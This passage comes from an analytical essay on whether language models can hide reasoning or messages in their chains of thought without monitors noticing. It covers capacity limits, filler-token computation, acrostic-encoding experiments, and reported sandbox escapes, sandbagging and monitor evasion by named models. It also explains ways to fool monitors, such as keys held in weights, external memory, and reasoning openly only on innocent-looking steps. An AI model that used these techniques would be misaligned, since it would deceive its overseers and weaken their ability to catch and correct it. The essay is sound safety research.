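But the complete distribution exists only after the last layer. To steer the choice towards a payload without changing the overall frequencies, the model would have to compute the ordinary probabilities in earlier layers and adjust them in the remaining ones. It might also need those probabilities later to decode a word it had written, and a late layer's result can't pass directly back to an early layer. The architecture doesn't rule this out, but the task is much easier for an outside program, which receives the finished probabilities before it has to choose.

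Even a separate program may not compute exactly the same probabilities twice. *STEALTH* (2026) is a scheme for receivers that can't count on recomputing the sender's distribution exactly. A model that continues its own text on the same machine should have less trouble, because it can reuse its stored results. An agent that resumes from a saved transcript on different hardware might face the same problem as a separate receiver.

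Exact knowledge is more than the model needs, though. Suppose that it misjudges 60% choices by 2 percentage points and uses all of them for its payload. By the formula for independent choices, the divergence is

0.02² / (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.0008 nats,

or about 0.0012 bits per choice. The total reaches 3 bits, the level in the earlier wording example, after about 2,500 choices. If a fifth of the tokens offer such a choice, this takes about 12,500 tokens. Up to that length the payload can grow in proportion to the text, and after that the model has to use a smaller and smaller fraction of its choices.

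An error of 0.2 percentage points would postpone the limit to about 1.25 million tokens, because the divergence depends on the square of the error. A model with fairly good knowledge of its own habits might therefore never write enough for the square-root law to restrict it. This calculation assumes that the monitor knows the innocent probabilities but reads only the text. It also assumes that the model can encode and decode efficiently, which takes more than knowing the probabilities.

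### Where the key would have to be

Except in special cases, perfect security also requires a secret key. Wang and Moulin found that a fixed code without a key generally can't reproduce the innocent distribution. Their general construction uses a secret ordering of the cover's elements as its key, which takes about 118,000 bits for 10,000 elements. No key is necessary if the cover consists of fair coin tosses, the warden only reads them, and the message itself looks random.

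A model that reasons to itself can keep a key in its weights or in the text it is reading. Its developer can inspect both, so the usual assumption that the warden lacks the key seems to fail.

A developer with a full copy of the network might still be unable to extract the key, because a large model has billions of weights and nothing marks the ones that determine how it encodes a hidden result. The proof by Hopper and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the monitor has no copy of the key.

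A theorem rules out one possible source of keys. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that write a text one token at a time. Such a program can reread everything it has written, but carries only limited private memory from one token to the next. The paper proves that a program with no private memory can closely imitate one with k bits of it, using about 2^k times as much computation. For 10 bits, that is about a thousand times as much.

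An ordinary language model has essentially no private memory in this sense, because it could recompute all the intermediate results it stores for speed from the prompt and the text. This makes it hard for a model to invent a new secret while it writes. An ordinary program can pick a secret number at random, remember it, and use it to produce any amount of random-looking text. A model without private memory would have to work the number out again from the visible text at every step, which good encryption makes infeasible. Arnon and colleagues conclude that programs with little private memory can't set up certain kinds of covert cryptographic channels, and they suggest limiting memory as a safeguard against secret coordination between AI agents.

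The theorem allows the prompt and the weights to be built into the program, so it doesn't rule out a model using a secret key that it learned in training or received in its instructions. Arnon and colleagues also note that external resources can supply the private memory that the model lacks. For example, an agent that can save files outside the monitored transcript may have all the private memory it needs.

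A developer who can't find a key may still be able to detect its use. A copy of a model can use any rule that the model uses to decode its own text. Anwar and colleagues propose comparing the model with a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Suppose reading a transcript raises the first model's success rate on difficult programming tests by 30 percentage points and the trusted model's by 10. They call the 20-point difference the steganographic gap, and it suggests that the transcript contains help that only the first model can use.

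This comparison could work even against a perfectly secure scheme, because it tests what the model does with the text instead of the text's statistics. The result depends heavily on the choice of trusted model, since a gap can appear without any hidden content if that model is weaker or less adapted to the other model's style of reasoning.

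## How many hidden bits does reasoning need, and how much reasoning needs none?

A hidden calculation of s steps that passes b bits from each step to the next needs about s × b hidden bits. By that measure, the payloads calculated so far could carry from a few dozen to a few thousand simple steps. But a limit on payload applies only to information that passes through the text. A model can also compute inside the network, which takes no payload, and models got much better at this in 2026. Models still have to write things down to complete long sequential tasks, but they can now do longer tasks than before without doing so.

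### Steps times state

In a shell game, someone puts a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups many times. A player only has to remember which of the five cups the ball is under now, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Suppose a model plays from a written list of swaps and records the ball's position in hidden content after each one. With the round numbers used earlier, the square-root law allowed 100 hidden bits in 10,000 tokens, enough to record the position after about 43 swaps. Perfect security allowed 5,000 bits in the same text, enough for about 2,150 swaps.

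The list of swaps doesn't count towards the payload, because it is already in the prompt. The model doesn't have to repeat old results either, since it can look back at them. Only new information that the visible text doesn't contain has to go into the hidden channel, and the amount varies a lot between tasks.

| What the model has to record at each step | Bits per step | Steps in 100 bits | Steps in 5,000 bits |
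|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a count is odd or even | 1 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Which of five cups hides the ball | 2.32 | 43 | 2,153 |
| The order of five different cups | 6.91 | 14 | 723 |
| A running total between 0 and 999 | 9.97 | 10 | 501 |
| A complete chess position | About 148 | 0 | 33 |

A plan is more like prose than like a running total. Scheibner and colleagues put the entropy of English at less than half a bit per character for a reader who has seen enough of the text. At half a bit per character, 100 bits could hold about 200 characters, or about 35 words, and 5,000 bits could hold about 1,700 words. These figures assume nearly perfect compression, and a model would have to compress and decompress the plan internally.

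Mistakes increase the payload that hidden reasoning needs. A model that reads back each hidden result correctly 99% of the time will get through 43 steps without an error about 65% of the time, but practically never through 2,150. To have the same chance of completing the longer calculation, it could misread only about one result in 5,000. Because the sampler sometimes picks a less likely word, the model would have to use extra payload to guard against errors.

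On the other hand, a model doesn't have to write something after every step. If it can follow k swaps inside the network, it only needs to record every k-th position, and the cost falls to

s × b / k.

With k = 10, the same 100 bits are enough for about 430 swaps. The value of k depends on what the network can compute between one written result and the next, and nothing in the theory of steganography limits it.

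### What a network can compute before it has to write

Complexity theory gives a partial answer by treating the network as a circuit. A circuit is made of simple gates, each of which computes one bit from other bits. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen in sequence. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so its depth stays the same however long the input is, but each layer can process the whole input at once.

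The class TC⁰ captures this combination. It contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. These circuits can include threshold gates, which check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain that earlier work places a transformer's single pass in TC⁰, assuming its arithmetic has limited precision.

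The class NC¹ allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, using gates with only two inputs, so doubling the input length adds a fixed number of layers. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and complexity theorists generally conjecture that some NC¹ problems are not in TC⁰.

A sum modulo 10 (the last digit of the total) is in TC⁰. Threshold gates can count how many 1s, 2s and so on the list contains, and a short fixed calculation turns those counts into the answer. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so they can all be processed in parallel. In principle, a network of fixed depth could add up a list of any length this way without writing down any subtotals.

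In the shell game, the order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 leaves it under cup 3. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order leaves it under cup 2. With three or four cups, the problem still breaks down into a fixed number of rounds of modular counting, so it stays in TC⁰. With five cups this no longer works. David Barrington proved in 1986 that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as conjectured, no network of fixed depth can follow the ball through an unlimited number of swaps, and at some point the model has to write down where the ball is.

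That point may be a long way off. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, and each extra round doubles the number of swaps the network can handle. A network with dozens of layers has room for ten rounds, though it would have to learn the method first. So the theory gives a reason to expect k to be finite for this kind of problem, but not to expect it to be small.

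Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit because each pass can start from the last recorded position. Pfau and colleagues note that a long enough chain of thought gives transformers expressive power beyond TC⁰.

### Dots that do work

Extra tokens can help a model even if they contain no information. The network runs all its layers again at every token, and later tokens can use the stored results. A row of dots therefore lets the model do more computation, but it carries no hidden bits because the dots are always the same.

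Early tests on commercial models found no benefit. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on standard questions with filler tokens than when they answered immediately. Pfau and colleagues wanted to know whether this was a limit of the design, so they trained a very small transformer, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on problems suited to parallel work. In one of these, the model sees a list of items such as 01, 10, 73 and 27 and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero modulo 10 in every digit. (Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.)

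Twelve items can form 220 triples, while one layer of attention, the operation that lets tokens use each other's results, mainly compares pairs. When dots are added as filler tokens, each dot can add up one pair, and the next layer can check whether a third item completes the triple. The last token then checks whether any dot found a match. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots and failed without them, even with five times as much training. On a second problem, involving pairs of disguised numbers, it reached 94% with filler tokens.

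The model learned to use the dots only when Pfau and colleagues trained it on written solutions that already split the problem into independent parts. It didn't learn to use them from more natural solutions, in which later steps depended on earlier ones. They also point out that dots leave a transformer inside TC⁰. In effect, dots make the network wider but not deeper, so they should help it check many combinations at once but not follow five cups indefinitely.

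Large models now benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions with a clear intermediate result. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The model has to find that da is 81 before it can reach the answer, 164. With filler between the question and the answer, accuracy on these problems rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Gains on other tasks were smaller. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

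Dots, counting and the alphabet all worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, and filler stopped helping once it got very long. A later reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, could also produce the filler itself. When it wrote 25 counting tokens instead of reasoning in words, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46%.

To find out what happens at the dots, Brauer and colleagues translated the network's internal values at each layer into the tokens they most resembled. In the tungsten and carbon example, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually there but the sum wasn't. The researchers also copied the stored results at the dots from one equation problem into the run for another. This changed the model's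 answer in 35% of pairs, which shows that the model was using those results. In 6% of pairs, the model gave the answer to the other problem.

The pattern fits the circuit argument. With dots, the intermediate results appeared in the same order through the layers as in a single pass, but spread over more positions. In a written chain of thought, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down.

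Ordinary prose could serve the same purpose as dots. Pfau and colleagues mention "Lorem ipsum" or a repetition of the question as possible filler, as long as producing it leaves the network with spare capacity. A harmless discussion of unit tests might also work. If the model would have written the same discussion without the hidden calculation, the text is perfectly secure by Cachin's definition. It would also contain zero hidden bits, so neither the square-root law nor the entropy ceiling would limit the calculation.

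Even a monitor that could decode every payload would learn nothing about a calculation that hides no bits in the text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, show that monitoring is possible only if the chain of thought shares some information with the output, and that this alone isn't enough. A row of identical dots shares no information with the output, while steganographic text may share a lot that the monitor can't extract.

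A developer can still look inside the network. Brauer and colleagues' method recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, without knowing the answers or training a decoder. But the problems they tested had only one or two well-defined intermediate values, and a plan for sabotage may not take the form of a number.

### Hard problems with no visible working

The jump that AISI measured, from problems that take a strong student 6 minutes to ones that take 40, also involved no hidden text. The minutes estimate how hard the problems are for people and don't correspond to a number of computing steps. GPT-6 Astra had caused alarm when it came out in September 2026, three months before AISI published these figures. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think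 without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that confused reporting could start "a race into unmonitorability". Both men's organisations had contributed to the paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

Better silent reasoning could weaken a limit on payload considerably, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a plan takes 240 minutes of work by the same scale, that it divides neatly into parts, and that the model has to record 50 bits after each part. A model that can do 6 minutes of work silently needs 40 parts and 2,000 hidden bits. One that can do 40 minutes needs 6 parts and 300 bits. Under the square-root law with a root rate of 1, the text has to be 4 million tokens long in the first case and only 90,000 in the second. Real plans don't divide so neatly, but the square law puts the monitor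 at a disadvantage here, because cutting the hidden bits to about a seventh cuts the necessary text to about a forty-fourth.

AISI had expected some decline, and in May 2026 it published a report on how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. Taylor and colleagues followed up that report with the tests of new models. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored. Shorter reasoning leaves less room for a payload, but a model may not need that room if it can do the work without writing it down.

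### What makes silent reasoning better

In an OpenAI study from November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues looked for the causes at four points in a model's development: pretraining, network design, reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models. As proxies for monitorability, they measured how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains (controllability).

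Performance without a chain of thought and controllability turned out to have different causes. Performance without a chain of thought improved with some changes to the network's design and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

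If lower perplexity is a main cause of better silent reasoning, ordinary progress will improve silent reasoning even if nobody trains a model to hide anything. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for a strong correlation between the two and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures. A correlation across successive models can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of other changes, such as size and depth. But a causal link is plausible, because predicting the next word of a worked solution often requires working out part of the solution.

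The timing also fits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's published perplexity curve as nearly flat for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and then improving sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model does better still. The curve may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI measured it on a small amount of text and changed how it splits text into tokens along the way.

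Lower perplexity should shrink the hidden channel. A base model that predicts text better usually has fewer plausible options at each token, which lowers the entropy rate h and therefore the maximum size of any hidden payload. Better prediction could thus reduce both the room for hidden bits and the need for them.

Design changes could matter even more for the circuit argument. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats press reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", and draganover also mentions reports that it is a looped transformer. Such a network runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Each loop adds depth without adding text, so the model can do more sequential computation before it has to write. With a fixed number of loops, the network remains in TC⁰, with a larger k. If the number of loops can grow with the difficulty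 of the problem, the argument that the model must eventually write out its five-cup tracking no longer holds.

### When one bit is enough

Some uses of a hidden channel need almost no capacity. With a prearranged signal, a model needs only one bit to warn another copy of itself that a task looks like a test, or to signal that both should now do something they can already do.

A growth law limits how fast the payload can increase, but it can't prevent the first hidden bit. Suppose the signal determines one choice between "can" and "is able", where innocent writers pick "can" 60% of the time. If the signal looks like a coin toss to the monitor, "can" appears 50% of the time, and the divergence from innocent writing is only about 0.03 bits. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must miss at least about 98% of these transcripts. It would have to combine about 100 transcripts to reach the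 3 bits of the earlier wording example.

A model can use one hidden bit only to choose between two existing plans, not to carry a chain of reasoning. Ten bits let it choose among 1,024 plans. It still has to make the plans somewhere else, either silently or in text that nobody monitors.

Within a single transcript, a model may not need to pass itself a hidden bit to keep track of whether it is being tested. If it can tell from the prompt that it is probably in a test, it can work this out again 5,000 tokens later. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It did so openly in its reasoning, but a model that could judge this silently would leave neither a remark nor a hidden bit in the transcript.

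### Why long tasks still need the text

The main counterargument is that the most dangerous tasks are long. Brauer and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that models struggle to evade monitors without significant help when a task requires a chain of thought. That claim is about the models of that time, and which tasks require a chain of thought has changed since. The logic still holds for any task a model can't do without writing out its reasoning.

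*Monitoring Monitorability* found, across several kinds of evaluation, that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. It also found that monitors do better when they read the reasoning than when they see only a model's actions. A longer text has more room for a hidden payload, but apparently also more room for the model to describe what it is doing.

AISI similarly found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. (It refused to try in 64% of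 runs, and the tested version had its safeguards switched off.) But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour needs long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

A long task doesn't always require long hidden reasoning. An agent that spends a day writing software can do nearly all its thinking in the open, because the work is legitimate. If it wants to leave a security hole, it only has to hide the reasoning behind that one decision, which may be short enough to do without writing it down. Copying itself off a company's servers may take much more hidden reasoning, because the whole plan is incriminating and each action may depend on what the previous one revealed. The safety argument therefore depends on how much reasoning the harmful part of a task needs beyond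 the honest part.

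## How much can models hide when they are asked to?

When given a ready-made code, the best models can hide about ten digits (up to 33 bits) in a paragraph of ordinary-looking prose. They mostly fail with longer messages. No one has yet convincingly shown a prompted model solving a problem while hiding its working in text about something else, although the newest models have far more control over what their chains of thought contain. None of these experiments tests the square-root law.

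### Early attempts

Karpov summarises several earlier attempts to get models to hide messages on request. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues got GPT-4 to pass on a secret in up to 26% of attempts. That same year, Mathew and colleagues measured hidden messages of up to about 4.6 bits, enough to pick one option out of 24. Another 2024 study, led by Karpov, reached 32 bits with prompting and extra training, but the sender and reader had to coordinate beforehand.

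The closest forerunner of NEST is *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025). It tested whether models without built-in reasoning could get an encoded message past a monitor, and whether they could find a route through a toy maze while hiding their working in the text. The codes were acrostics, which use the first letters of words or sentences, and schemes based on word counts. According to Karpov, the models showed some ability to pass messages, but the maze results were evidence against their ability to reason this way.

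### Counting in secret

NEST tests the two skills separately, on many more models. To test hidden messages, Karpov used the task from the coffee example, in which a model answers an everyday question while hiding one digit in the first letter of each sentence. Each prompt gave the model a sequence of evenly spaced numbers and a code for turning digits into letters. Karpov ran more than 10,000 trials on 34 models from six families, with sequences of 4 to 50 digits.

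Many models scored close to zero at every length. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but its accuracy fell steeply as the sequences got longer. The last column shows the number of digits multiplied by the accuracy.

| Digits in the sequence | Bits at 3.32 per digit | Numbers encoded correctly | Digits in correct numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 92% | 3.7 |
| 8 | 27 | 79% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 33 | 46% | 4.6 |
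| 16 | 53 | 29% | 4.6 |
| 26 | 86 | 19% | 4.9 |
| 50 | 166 | 12% | 6.0 |

The model conveyed about 4 to 6 digits on average, whether the sequence had 4 digits or 50. Asking for a longer message made the text longer but added hardly any hidden content.

Claude Opus 4.5 encoded the whole sequence correctly in 54% of trials at both 4 and 8 digits, and in none at 16 or 26. The paper's results table shows Grok Code Fast succeeding in 4% of trials at 16 digits and 1% at 26, although Karpov writes that no model got a whole sequence of 16 or more digits right.

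Numbers with several digits caused most of the errors. When every number in the sequence was a single digit, Claude Opus 4.5 got 77% of 4-digit sequences completely right and 100% of 8-digit ones. Oddly, the longer sequences were easier, and one reason may be that there are fewer possibilities. Only three rising sequences of eight evenly spaced single digits exist (0 to 7, 1 to 8 and 2 to 9), compared with twelve of length four.

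This also complicates the conversion to bits. A random digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so eight carry about 27 bits. But a reader who knew the message was one of three sequences would learn at most 1.6 bits from it. The 50-digit messages must have consisted of 25 two-digit numbers, and only 126 rising sequences of that kind exist, so each message carried about 7 bits instead of the 166 in the table.

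However, Karpov shuffled the code between trials, so the models couldn't rely on a memorised string of letters. A code that assigns ten letters at random can turn eight different digits into any of about 1.8 million strings. Writing the right one takes about 21 bits of control over the text, even if the message itself is nearly predictable. This figure is more useful for estimating what a model could hide, because a less predictable message would need similar control.

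The highest payload comes from a smaller screening test, in which Karpov asked six models to hide a ten-character number, with no hidden problem to solve. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini reproduced the number perfectly using the sentence acrostic, a payload of 33 bits if the digits were random. GPT-5.4 also got 98% of the characters right with a denser acrostic. Two methods that relied on formatting instead of wording failed on every model that tried them, with at most 9% of the message recovered. Each acrostic result comes from only five attempts, and the screening didn't check whether a monitor would notice.

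Thirty-three bits is a lot for ten sentences, which come to 200 tokens at 20 tokens each. With the two pairs of values used earlier, the square-root law allows between 14 and 64 bits, and perfect security allows between 40 and 100. But 33 bits is only enough to record the ball's position after each of 14 swaps in the five-cup shell game, or three running totals below 1,000. To hide any substantial reasoning, a model would have to keep up the same rate over a much longer text, and the counting results suggest that models of this generation lose track well before that length.

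### What the monitor missed

Karpov's monitor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read each answer together with the everyday question. It caught about 1 in 100 of the single-digit messages from Claude Opus 4.5, even though 97% of the hidden numbers were correct. Across the three leading models Karpov tested this way, it caught at most 12% in any group. Karpov notes that the monitor received no hint about the method. However, its instructions listed patterns in first letters among the warning signs. The shuffled letters don't spell anything, so a reader looking for a hidden word would find none.

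These figures measure how one reader performed, not how detectable the messages are. The standard theory assumes that the monitor knows the hiding method and lacks only the key. Karpov's code uses ten letters, which he estimates begin 55–60% of English words. A simple program could flag any answer in which every sentence starts with one of those letters, and it would catch every correctly encoded eight-digit message. If the letters also begin 55–60% of ordinary sentences, the program would wrongly flag about 1% of innocent eight-sentence answers and about 1 in 7,000 innocent 16-sentence answers.

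So a text can fool a capable reader and still be easy to detect statistically. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the prose seemed natural, but the evidence was in the frequencies, which a reader has no reason to count.

### Hiding the working

The other half of NEST tests whether a model can work through a problem in hidden content. Karpov used arithmetic expressions, long chains of additions, linear equations and mazes. The model had to answer an unrelated question in its visible text, hide its reasoning about the problem in an acrostic, and then give the solution on a separate line that the monitor didn't see.

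Such a test is informative only if the problem is hard enough that the model needs to work through it. Karpov adjusted the difficulty for each model, aiming for problems it could solve about 90% of the time with open reasoning and about 30% of the time when answering immediately. He then kept only the problems that the model had solved with open reasoning and failed without it.

Even so, a correct answer doesn't prove that the hidden text helped. The model might have solved the problem silently, or used the extra tokens as filler, as in the experiments with dots. Karpov therefore counted a problem as a success only if the model answered it correctly, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it had to answer immediately and when it wrote 400 dots first.

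The test covered Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. It used 50 problems for each of 18 combinations of model and problem type, leaving out two other combinations because no suitable difficulty existed. The success rate was never above 11% and was zero in most combinations. When reasoning openly, the models solved at least 92% of the problems in 17 of the 18 combinations.

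Karpov's measure is strict because it counts a problem as a failure whenever the dots also led to the right answer, even if the model really did hide its working. He therefore also ran a paired comparison with McNemar's test, which ignores problems where both methods had the same outcome. If hidden reasoning and dots were equally useful, each should succeed on about half of the remaining problems. Hidden reasoning counted as successful only if the answer was correct and the model showed no working openly.

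| Model | Only hidden reasoning succeeded | Only the dots succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

For the two GPT models, the difference could be due to chance. The Claude models did clearly better with the dots, so trying to hide their reasoning made them miss problems they could have solved by writing only dots. Hidden reasoning beat immediate answers in one combination, GPT-5.4-mini on equations, by 9 problems to 2. Karpov made 36 such comparisons, and we would expect about one result like this by luck.

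The models failed in different ways. Some ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, and some refused. Others produced an acrostic but got the problem wrong, or wrote text that looked as if it might contain a code but decoded to nothing. A model rarely solved many of the problems without the monitor catching it.

Karpov also checked whether the code was the obstacle, since remembering which letter stands for which digit might distract a model from the arithmetic. Letting the models choose how to write out their working made no real difference. Across two types of problem, hidden reasoning did better than the dots 14 times and worse 53 times.

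### Too much at once, or too little room?

Claude Opus 4.5 could encode eight single digits perfectly when it already had them, so Karpov concludes that the limit comes from having to reason and encode at the same time, not from the capacity of the channel.

The results don't support this equally well for every model. The sums for Claude Opus 4.6 had 25 numbers of three or four digits each. Even if it could add five of them silently and only had to record every fifth subtotal, it would still need to record four subtotals of four or five digits, which would take 16 to 20 sentences. In the screening test, it got only about 70% of the characters right in a ten-character message that it could copy from the prompt. It might therefore have failed at the sums even if combining the two tasks had added no difficulty.

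GPT-5.4 is better evidence for Karpov's conclusion. It could encode ten digits without a mistake. The arithmetic problems it was given had only seven numbers of up to three digits, so a few useful subtotals should have fit in those ten digits. It still did no better with hidden reasoning than with dots.

Karpov cites a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues that had similar results. It tested ten models on reasoning in 28 ciphers. The models didn't have to make their text look innocent, but they could still reason accurately only in the simplest ciphers.

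In either case, the text could have carried more hidden information. Karpov's instructions did not limit the length of an answer, so a model with the skill could have written more sentences. These models failed for more ordinary reasons than the square-root law and the entropy ceiling, which limit what even a perfectly competent hider could do.

### A longer test with a newer model

NEST measured models writing a few paragraphs with their built-in reasoning switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that is closer to real work. The model had to complete a software-engineering task while also solving a mathematics problem and hiding the numerical answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that GPT-6 Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. A monitor checked its chain of thought and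 actions for work on any irrelevant mathematics.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed almost completely on some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task. GPT-6 Astra solved them, but the monitor caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that GPT-6 Astra probably can't do complex reasoning that needs a chain of thought without its monitors noticing.

This result fills some of the gaps in NEST because it comes from long reasoning by a current model. The test also made hiding difficult. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, points out that the monitor was looking specifically for secret mathematics, and that mathematics is unusually hard to do without writing it down. The post treats the result as evidence against strong and consistent steganographic reasoning, but guesses that a model could learn it under enough training pressure.

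It also disputes OpenAI's suggestion, based on the result, that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that don't need a chain of thought. Someone who knows that the police read their notebook can still use it to plan a crime by writing down only facts that look harmless. Similarly, a model could use its chain of thought for the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task. The transcript would then contain real reasoning in plain language, with no hidden message for a steganography detector to find.

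### Control over the chain of thought

A model that can't follow a simple rule while reasoning is unlikely to be able to hide its reasoning in a code. Controllability tests measure this simpler skill by checking how often a model obeys a constraint on its chain of thought, such as leaving out certain content. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes results from an OpenAI system card. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The system card also reports a test by AISI, in which GPT-6 Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%.

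The trend had seemed more reassuring earlier in the year. According to the same commentary, Chen and colleagues found in a March 2026 OpenAI paper that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, whereas Pachocki and colleagues found in the November study that reinforcement learning can increase it.

All these figures depend on length, because GPT-6 Astra, like earlier models, controls its reasoning less reliably over long stretches. If a model gets through 1,000 tokens without a slip 61% of the time, and slips are equally likely at every point, it will get through 10,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. Real slips may cluster, so this is only an illustration. A model can also lower its chance of slipping by writing less, and AISI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models.

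We can't use controllability to calculate how many bits a model can hide. A model can avoid a topic by following the same rule throughout a text, but to hide a message it has to make different choices in different places, depending on the message. The commentary argues that the two skills are related. If a model can follow any convention it receives, it could presumably follow one for encoding. But it would still need a convention that it could use later without ever having written it down, which is the problem of the missing key again.

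The more immediate use of a model's control over its chain of thought is to leave things out. Neither growth law limits this, because omission requires no hidden payload. When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to be less monitorable on impossible coding tasks, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer of its cheats than when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such difference. When told to, GPT-6 Astra could also deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI thinks it probably couldn't reliably catch this if the model did it unprompted.

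Most of these results come from models that had explicit instructions. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use. But *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that a model trained to have a more controllable chain of thought also revealed less about its side tasks, without being asked to hide them.

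### Reading the low scores

A low score in a prompting experiment can mean that the model refused the task. Karpov left Claude Opus 4.7 out of the reasoning test because it refused the acrostic in screening and returned empty answers. GPT-5.2 refused in about half of its counting trials. In six of its 644 trials, it wrote that it couldn't help with hidden encoding but then encoded part of the sequence. GPT-4.1, an older model, scored higher than the GPT-5 series, which Karpov links to the newer models' refusals. Refusals mattered less among Claude models, whose average accuracy on the counting task rose from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5.

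Karpov also chose the encoding schemes. An acrostic is easy to describe and score, but it forces awkward word choices and requires keeping track of letters. A model might find another code much easier, such as one based on choosing between near-synonyms. Karpov didn't search for better codes, and he says that prompting can't reveal abilities that would appear only after further training.

Switching off built-in reasoning rules out models that can't work without it, which is why NEST includes no Gemini models. It also prevents a model from privately drafting its hidden message before writing the visible text. This restriction is fair for a monitored chain of thought, because the monitor would read the drafts too. But a model that can plan an encoding without writing it out would need drafts less, and models have become much better at such silent reasoning since those in NEST came out.

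The cover texts were also short. The longest counting task required only 50 sentences, or about 1,000 tokens, while an agent's chain of thought can be a hundred times as long. If a model could encode one random digit per sentence for 10,000 tokens, it would hide about 1,660 bits. In the example with 2,000 free wording choices, the limit under the square-root law was about 450 bits. A model that could hide that much would therefore be in the range where the law matters, but no one has shown that prompting can make a model do it.

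NEST varies length more than the other prompting studies, but it can't distinguish growth in proportion to n from growth in proportion to √n, because the message and the text always grew together, at one digit per sentence, and Karpov doesn't report how detection changed with length. The closest thing to a length effect comes from OpenAI's tests of forbidden side tasks. *astra is hard to monitor* reports that GPT-6 Astra, when given guidance, evaded its chain-of-thought monitor fairly consistently up to roughly 10,000 tokens, and much less often after that. This is what we would expect if every extra page gave the model another chance to slip. The result doesn't show how many bits the model could have hidden, because evading this monitor mostly meant not mentioning the side task.

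## What can models learn to hide when they are trained to?

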